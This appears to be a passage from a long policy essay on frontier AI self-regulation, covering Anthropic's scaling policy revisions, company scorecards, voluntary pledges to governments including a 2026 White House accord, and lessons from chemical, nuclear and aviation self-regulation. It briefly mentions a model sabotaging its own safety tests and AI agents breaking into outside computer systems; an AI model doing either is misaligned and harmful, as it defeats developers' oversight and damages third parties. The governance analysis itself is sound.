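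Neither promise applies if Anthropic is about as advanced as a careless rival, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. This situation is realistic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a field with a sizable number of actors able to build powerful AI, and Amodei has said that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but it always had that freedom, as does a company with no framework.

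Anthropic is right that a lone pause does little to slow the field, but the old promise to pause also guarded against dangers that a company creates itself. If thieves steal a company's model weights, or its own model sabotages its safety tests, the company has added to the danger whatever its rivals are doing. A pause to fix such problems can be worthwhile even if no other company pauses.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will release a model whenever it finds its own arguments reasonable. He still prefers that Anthropic abandon its commitments openly rather than break them silently. Defenders of the change point out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions mentioned that rivals might not follow. Critics reply that if the commitments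 had always been conditional, Anthropic could have written them that way.

In 2025, OpenAI and Google had already tied their safeguards to the behaviour of rivals. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that adopting it might depend on whether other companies adopted similar protocols. The Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

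Also in 2026, Google raised its security standard for models with a high risk of misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminal or terrorist groups. In May OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the EU, but kept its 2025 framework as the foundation. The new document includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is one of the three main categories in the 2025 framework.

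A company can also weaken a framework without changing its central promise. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. In the framework's first year, Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed tests. On 14 May 2025 it decided that the ASL-3 security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to.

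There were reasonable arguments for both changes, and Anthropic recorded them in a public log. But a rule only weakly constrains a company that can change it shortly before it applies.

### What the scorecards measure

SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded twelve frameworks in December 2025. It used 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The criteria came from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

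SaferAI's low marks were to be expected, because it compared a three-year-old practice with nuclear safety. Its more useful finding is that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use. SaferAI also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

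The Future of Life Institute assesses companies' conduct as well as their written frameworks. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators, up to 3 June. The evidence came from published documents, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for its safety framework |
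|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The institute also campaigns, and organised both the 2023 pause letter and an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Two indicators out of 37 are unlikely to explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral, but small differences in rank mean little.

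xAI's case shows how much depends on the method. METR's count includes xAI among the nine companies with conditions for halting a release. The institute's reviewers, using evidence from several months later, found no procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release. A framework can mention a halt and still give nobody the job of ordering one.

Neither scorecard can test whether a company would keep a promise once doing so hurt its business. Scores also go out of date quickly. SaferAI graded Anthropic while the company still promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did, and Anthropic dropped that promise two months later. Companies also have little incentive to make their promises more precise. California's S.B. 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one.

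### When companies held models back

The release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 is a fairly clear case of a framework influencing development, because Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a result of its testing. It might have added some of them anyway, but the framework required it to have them ready at launch. There is no sign that the safeguards delayed the model much.

The framework does not explain Anthropic's best-known restriction. In April 2026 the company limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser. According to the Future of Life Institute, some of these attacks cost less than $50 per run. None of the thresholds in Anthropic's current policy concerns cyberattacks, and its log shows no such threshold removed since April. The company seems to have acted on its own judgement of an obvious danger.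 The restriction delayed public access by about two months, until the June release of Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, and gave Anthropic time to build protections. But the company could have chosen not to restrict the model without breaking its policy.

OpenAI's framework does cover cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level, which calls for safeguards even during development. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests. The framework thus led to a prompt public warning about an unreleased model, which outsiders would not otherwise have received. By November the public could use a version of Astra, and outsiders cannot tell how much sooner OpenAI would have released it without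 the finding.

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic reached its own threshold for automated AI research on 10 November, and declared this in a filing for its stock market listing. One way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the difference. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much compute and its algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice the rate, the developer would make two years of progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

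This threshold is even harder to test for than the one for weapons, because it concerns a trend and its causes instead of a single model's abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it has since redefined the threshold twice. In November it relied on forecasts for future models, and did not think its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold. Forecasts let a company act before the acceleration shows up in test scores. But Zinner points out that readers cannot check the determination, because Anthropic has not published enough of the forecasts behind it.

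Because Anthropic has met the threshold, it must pursue ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical development work, use AI to search those logs for signs of trouble, and have outsiders review its risk reports if it redacts important parts. It has to slow down only if one of the two conditions about rivals also holds.

Three weeks later Amodei announced the six-week delay in pretraining, which moved the start from November to January. The forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. He mentioned neither the threshold nor the policy in that passage. The same concerns may well have motivated both decisions, but the framework did not force the delay.

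Anthropic also took steps that are harder to reverse than a change of schedule. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier-advancing model in research to improve later models.

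Some readers of the forum post suspected that the delay had little effect on Anthropic's work. One suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise may have had other causes, but it is some evidence that a company can announce a short delay without its share price falling.

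On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

The report relies on insiders, and outsiders cannot tell how widespread these views are. If the employees are right, the frameworks offer them little help. Anthropic's staff can report a breach of the policy anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. But an employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to keep training has no breach to report if the company has published its risk analysis and followed its own procedures.

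## Joint pledges by companies to governments

A company can change its own safety framework as soon as its executives and board agree. A promise made to a government together with rivals is more awkward to abandon, because the government and the rivals will notice. A joint promise might also relieve some competitive pressure, because a company that spends on testing is at less of a disadvantage if its rivals do too, provided it can see that they do.

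### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to:

1. have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers and flaws, a practice known as red-teaming;
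2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft, including theft by insiders;
4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by paying rewards;
5. develop ways to identify AI-generated sound and images;
6. report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
7. study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
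8. use AI on major problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market, so it did not apply to a new model that matched GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noted that the commitments left out the hardest decisions. The companies promised to test their models but did not say how the results would affect a release or whether senior staff had to see them. They also did not say when a company should publish a model's weights, which Meta and most of the others disagreed about.

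### The Frontier Model Forum

Five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum develops common methods for evaluations and safeguards, and it gives its members a channel for the information they promised to share. In March 2025, it announced an agreement under which members can share information about flaws such as new ways around a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to break into their systems, and dangerous abilities they find in their models.

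Competitors risk breaking antitrust law when they coordinate, and Ee and O'Brien thought that the White House's endorsement might ease this worry. Coordination can improve safeguards because a trick that gets one company's model to help with a weapon may well work on its rivals' models, and a warning lets them fix the weakness before anyone exploits it. Such warnings steer development without slowing it. However, the public cannot see how much the forum's members tell one another, and the forum does not inspect them or penalise them for withholding information.

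### Scoring sixteen companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on the 2023 commitments. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it.

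The team searched reports, policies and blog posts that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. It added an automated search to catch documents it had missed, and left out leaks and press coverage. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had kept that part of the promise, and 0 otherwise.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17% and 11 companies scored zero, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged a little over half.

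A company could score zero on a commitment it had kept, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. It might have good reason to stay silent about security, since a detailed account of its defences could help a thief. Some information may also belong partly to a government or another company, which would have to agree to its release. Wang and colleagues acknowledge all this but think companies could disclose more than they do without harming their business or security.

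The scores can also be too generous. The team relied on the companies' own statements, so a company that described a security programme and ran it badly would still score 1. Some indicators are easy to meet. For example, almost any published safety paper would seem to satisfy the indicator for whether a company "advances AI safety research".

Some of the low scores have innocent explanations. Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off date, while the first seven companies had seventeen. Several signatories mostly use other companies' models and have few weights of their own to protect. Meta, which scored zero on protecting weights, was publishing the weights of its best models, although it still had unreleased weights to protect.

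The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Membership may have helped, but these companies are also large developers with the most staff to write safety documents. More importantly, the study cannot show whether the commitments changed what any company did. Wang and colleagues propose that companies report publicly, six months after signing a pledge, what they did to fulfill each promise. They also propose that each promise state what counts as keeping it and apply only to companies whose business it fits.

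### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each made a more verifiable pledge to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also pledged to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The signatories included Mistral from France and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, from China.

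Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in early February 2025, days before the summit, and xAI published a draft. They might have written such documents eventually, but the deadline seems to have at least hurried them. The pledge did not guarantee good frameworks. Mistral signed it, and in 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave the company an F for its framework.

The promise to stop in the extreme case has lasted less well. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all backed away from pausing unilaterally, and the Seoul commitments contain no penalty for doing so. Publishing a document on time would have little effect on a company's business, but holding back a model would be a considerable sacrifice.

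### The White House accord of 2026

President Trump has preferred to make requests of AI companies rather than impose rules on them. In June 2026 he signed an executive order asking companies to give the government early access to their models. The final order allowed 30 days for this voluntary review, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

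On 29 September, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the idea came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. He circulated a draft before the meeting, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped win support for it.

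Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments. No Chinese developer signed the accord.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the accord, which fits on one page and asks each company for four "layers" of control. It originally had no timetable. On 3 December the companies agreed dates with the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that oversees the accord for the White House. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them.

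| Layer | What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
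| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the audit |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes any problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The first layer names cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks in particular.

Large companies use a similar arrangement for their accounts. Managers keep financial controls, internal auditors check them, an outside firm audits the accounts, and a board committee oversees the process. But for companies listed on American stock exchanges, the law requires an annual audit, auditors follow common standards, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. The accord has similar roles but none of these rules. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to write standards, but until they do, each company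 and its auditor can largely decide what the audit covers.

The board committee may also be less independent than it sounds, because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace any director.

### The Dumfries House Principles

In early December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and other developers signed ten principles that resulted from a meeting with King Charles III at Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that hosts conferences on relations with the United States, drafted the principles. Signatories promise to build AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and stays under human control. Other principles concern fairness, human dignity and the environment.

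LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the principles are so general that an outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken one. They resemble the ACM's code of ethics more than a safety framework, and there is little reason to expect them to affect what developers build more than that code does.

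### A start or a substitute for law

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the White House accord as in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) cite Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, as saying that the accord leaves room for innovation, including in safety.

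There is a reasonable case for starting this way, because nobody yet knows which tests and controls work best, and companies can revise a shared standard faster than Congress can amend a law. The accord itself states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The December deadlines lend this case some support, since undated promises had gained a timetable within ten weeks.

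Critics think the accord takes the place of a law. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubts that the public should trust self-policing so much when failures will have greater consequences as models improve.

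Trump's own remarks support the critics' case. Rugaber and colleagues report that on the day of the signing he promised not to limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". A voluntary standard puts more pressure on companies if they expect a law to follow when they fail, and Trump had just told them not to expect one. Participants also disagreed about what the accord had achieved. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as mission accomplished.

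The history of the 2023 commitments also supports the critics' concern. The companies meant them to last until regulations covered the same issues. More than three years later, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described Congress as still at an impasse and the new accord as a stopgap. But the pledges are unlikely to be the main cause of the impasse, because Congress was divided over AI anyway and Trump opposed new rules. In September 2026 the realistic alternative to the accord was probably no federal commitment at all. The critics' concern will matter more in 2027, when a new Congress takes up AI bills and their opponents can argue that the companies already have auditors.

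### How the pledges do on the five tests

Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking or had already promised some of the steps in the accord. Anthropic, for example, had already promised outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances. The accord probably requires the most change from companies with weaker practices, such as xAI. An internal team and an outside auditor could significantly improve xAI's practices if the company gives them enough access and authority.

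The accord applies from an earlier stage of development than the 2023 commitments, because it covers controls during training. "Deployment" could also include a company's use of a model in its own work, though the text is unclear on this. The accord's coverage of companies is less complete, because Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest American technology companies, have not joined, and neither have the Chinese developers.

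Outsiders will be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year's Eve, but they may never learn what the auditor finds. Under the accord, the findings go to the board committee, and the company does not have to publish them. The task force is also building a system for companies to report incidents to the government. The task force's leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but they had discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting.

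A company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty. LaCasse calls the deadlines "binding" but adds that nobody knows what would happen after a breach. Trump's phrase is "morally binding". Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding", which fits better.

Existing law could still give the promises some force. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a false claim about safety controls might count as deception. Trump does not seem to have this in mind, since he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI but, as Duball points out, left out the commission. California's S.B. 53 is more promising because it would oblige a large developer to keep any promises under the accord that it wrote into its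 safety framework.

The accord should survive competition fairly well, because complying takes money and staff but hardly any time. No layer requires a company to stop training or delay a release during an audit. A company could hire its auditor on 31 December, release a new model in February, receive the audit in the summer and still meet every deadline. The company would have promised to fix any serious flaw the auditor found, but by then the public would have been using the model for months. The accord may therefore steer development, mostly by getting companies to find and fix faults they would otherwise have missed, but nothing in it would slow development.

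## What self-regulation achieved in other industries

The chemical, nuclear power and aviation industries have all tried self-regulation, and researchers and investigators have studied the results closely. As with frontier AI, a company's failure in these industries can kill people who never did business with it. A simple model of competition helps explain why self-regulation worked much better in some cases than in others.

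### Why rivals cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given ability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also differ in "enmity", which is 0 if they don't care who succeeds and 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

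When no team knows how able it or anyone else is, each one settles on a safety level of

μ / (e × n),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is their enmity and μ is the range of ability among them. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, both choose complete safety.

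Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when rivals know each other's ability. For the two fierce rivals, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because whoever is only slightly ahead takes large risks to stay ahead.

The model has a single race with a single winner. So far, AI companies have released one product after another and shared the market. A made-up example with two firms captures this better. Suppose the market is worth 100 and safety work costs each firm 10. If both firms make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one cuts safety work, it releases its product sooner and takes 70. Each firm that cuts safety work also creates a risk of an accident, with an expected cost of 10 to itself and, because the public blames both firms, 10 to its rival. The table gives firm A's profit first, then firm B's.

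| | B spends on safety | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A spends on safety** | 40, 40 | 10, 60 |
| **A cuts safety** | 60, 10 | 30, 30 |

A earns 20 more by cutting, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both cut and earn 30 each, although they would earn 40 each if both spent.

A penalty changes this if its expected cost is more than 20. If inspectors catch only one offender in ten, the fine must be more than 200, twice the value of the whole market.

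If shared liability costs both firms more than 30 for each accident risk, neither gains by cutting corners. A lighter liability won't stop a firm from cutting corners, but it gives the rival a reason to watch that firm, because the rival pays for accidents it did not cause.

Being able to check whether a rival spends on safety helps if the firms expect to keep competing. Suppose A spends on safety as long as it can see that B does, and permanently cuts that spending once B cheats. B gains 20 when it cheats and loses 10 in every later round, so it loses overall by cheating if it expects more than two further rounds. But if the firms expect one of them to win outright, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, B expects no later rounds and so no later losses.

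### Chemicals

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. Companies chose their own targets and graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described this approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

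*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. It used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members, even though emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade.

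The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, and members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. But *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants up to 2001 and, after correcting for the kind of firm that joins, estimated that members' plants polluted 15.9% more than comparable plants outside the programme.

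The same two researchers found that Responsible Care did reduce accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates the reduction at 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, or 69%. A second method gave a reduction of only 0.66, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but both estimates show a reduction. A likely reason for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If the same pattern holds in AI, companies will do better at preventing the theft of their model weights than at preventing harm to people outside the company.

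From 2005 the association required members to have independent certification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compared accidents at 1,460 plants between 1995 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect of certification. Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the White House accord will work mainly because companies must hire auditors.

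### Nuclear power

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams of experts, including staff from other operators, to inspect each plant. It grades the plants and tells the industry's chief executives which ones are doing badly. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) credits INPO with a large improvement in safety.

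The title of his book refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry. Federal law also requires the owners of all the other reactors to contribute, up to a limit, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers.

INPO also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO twice showed the commission its assessment of a plant, and the commission then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored its peers therefore risked regulatory action as well as embarrassment.

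Rees had no comparison group, and the commission tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from INPO. The operators had less reason to cut safety than the two firms in the table. Most were regional monopolies that could pass the cost of safety on to their customers, and none could win another's customers by cutting safety.

### Aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve work on its behalf. It has done this for decades, and flying became extremely safe in that time, but the arrangement failed on Boeing's 737 MAX.

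Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Late in development, Boeing made the software much more powerful, but the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not know this. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of the planes crashed after the sensor failed, killing 346 people.

A House transportation committee investigation found in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA and that the FAA had supervised the company poorly. The Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA answered to both the agency and Boeing, which paid their salaries. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who responded had perceived potential "undue pressure".

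Better information alone would not have been enough. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

### The conditions for success

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial plants that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to keep it, so self-regulation did least for the plants that most needed to improve. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement.

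Andrew King reached a similar view after years of studying such programmes. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* summarises his conclusion that effective programmes rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, have someone impartial check compliance, and give members a forum for revising the rules.

Together with the three industries, this research suggests four conditions for success.

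| Condition | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | 737 MAX certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator ready to step in | For pollution law, but not for the codes | Yes | Yes, but it depended on Boeing for information |
| Inspection by peers, with sanctions | No | Yes | No, Boeing's own employees did the checking |
| Exposure to another company's failure | Shared reputation | Shared reputation and liability | Weak, since rivals could gain customers |
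| Measurable performance | Yes for emissions, but the codes set no targets | Yes, for example emergency shutdowns | Crashes, which come too late |

### How frontier AI compares

The government can hurt frontier developers, but its actions are hard to predict. After blocking access to Fable 5 in June 2026, it put similar pressure on OpenAI, and a July article in Lawfare reports that informal negotiations ended both restrictions. Nuclear operators knew roughly what the commission wanted, but AI companies have no published standard they could meet to avoid the next intervention, and Trump has promised not to limit development. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the White House accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight to back it.

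A regulator also has to find out what went wrong. The EU requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The article attributes this partly to uncertainty about what the law requires.

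AI companies do not inspect one another, even within the Frontier Model Forum. In April, Lawfare described xAI as the only major frontier developer outside the forum. Peer inspection would also be more awkward than in nuclear power, because a Google engineer inspecting OpenAI would see a direct competitor's secrets. A common body with its own permanent staff could reduce that problem.

AI companies are somewhat exposed to one another's failures. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026, for example, led to political demands on the whole industry. But if one company's model causes harm, a rival may benefit by gaining its customers. In *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) points out that a shared reputation also invites free riding, because a careless company benefits from the good name that others maintain. AI developers have no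 shared liability like that of nuclear operators, which would give them a direct financial interest in a competitor's precautions.

Safety is much harder to measure in AI than in chemicals, where King and Lenox could look up each plant's emissions. The Council on Foreign Relations observed in July that no institution, public or private, had evaluated frontier models at scale. The models' abilities are easy to compare, and companies advertise their benchmark scores. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, information about rivals' abilities makes the race more dangerous. A promise to match a rival's precautions, however, depends on evidence about those precautions.

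The comparison with older industries fails partly because AI changes faster. Responsible Care took about 16 years to require outside certification, while AI companies replace their best models within months. INPO and Responsible Care also began after disasters, and an industry can't rely on learning from disasters if its worst accidents might be irreversible.

INPO is also a poor model for overseeing foreign developers. Every plant it inspected was subject to American law, but an American body could not inspect DeepSeek or Moonshot. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin argues that no country can decide alone which AI capabilities exist, because researchers publish their knowledge and anyone can buy computing power. This is too pessimistic about the next few years, since few companies can afford to train a frontier model. But it is a good reason to expect a purely American scheme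 to become less effective as Chinese models catch up.

### Wheeler's case against relying on companies

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, thinks self-regulation cannot be enough. In a 2024 Brookings article, he and Blair Levin expected that without enforceable standards for everyone, there would be a "race to the bottom" in which some companies cut corners for profit and leave society to deal with the consequences. In the payoff table, this is the outcome in which both firms cut. *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026), published three weeks or less before the accord, stresses that AI companies must be made to decide in the public interest. After the signing, Wheeler objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight.

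The best argument for self-regulation is that AI companies know things regulators don't. Their staff build the models, run most of the tests and see new abilities first. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) adds that frontier AI moves faster than federal rulemaking. A regulator without enough expertise might also demand the wrong tests.

This argument strongly supports having companies help design the tests, but only weakly supports letting them judge the results. The FAA missed the danger of the 737 MAX partly because it understood the plane less well than Boeing's engineers did. Expertise and outside authority can be combined, as they were in nuclear power, where INPO's inspectors knew the industry from the inside and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could still close a plant.

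Stockbroking has a similar arrangement. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that draws on the industry to write rules, inspect firms and expel offenders, while a federal agency supervises it and reviews its rules, as the Cato Institute explains. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a version for AI that the companies would fund. Fortune (2026) reports the objection that a regulator funded by the firms it polices has a conflict of interest.

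Some of the companies have moved towards Wheeler's position. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, says Google prefers an industry-backed body under federal oversight, though with voluntary audits. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, goes further for OpenAI and calls for mandatory national safety requirements. A company that already spends heavily on safety has a commercial reason to want rules that bind its rivals too.

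## Outside testing and auditing of AI developers

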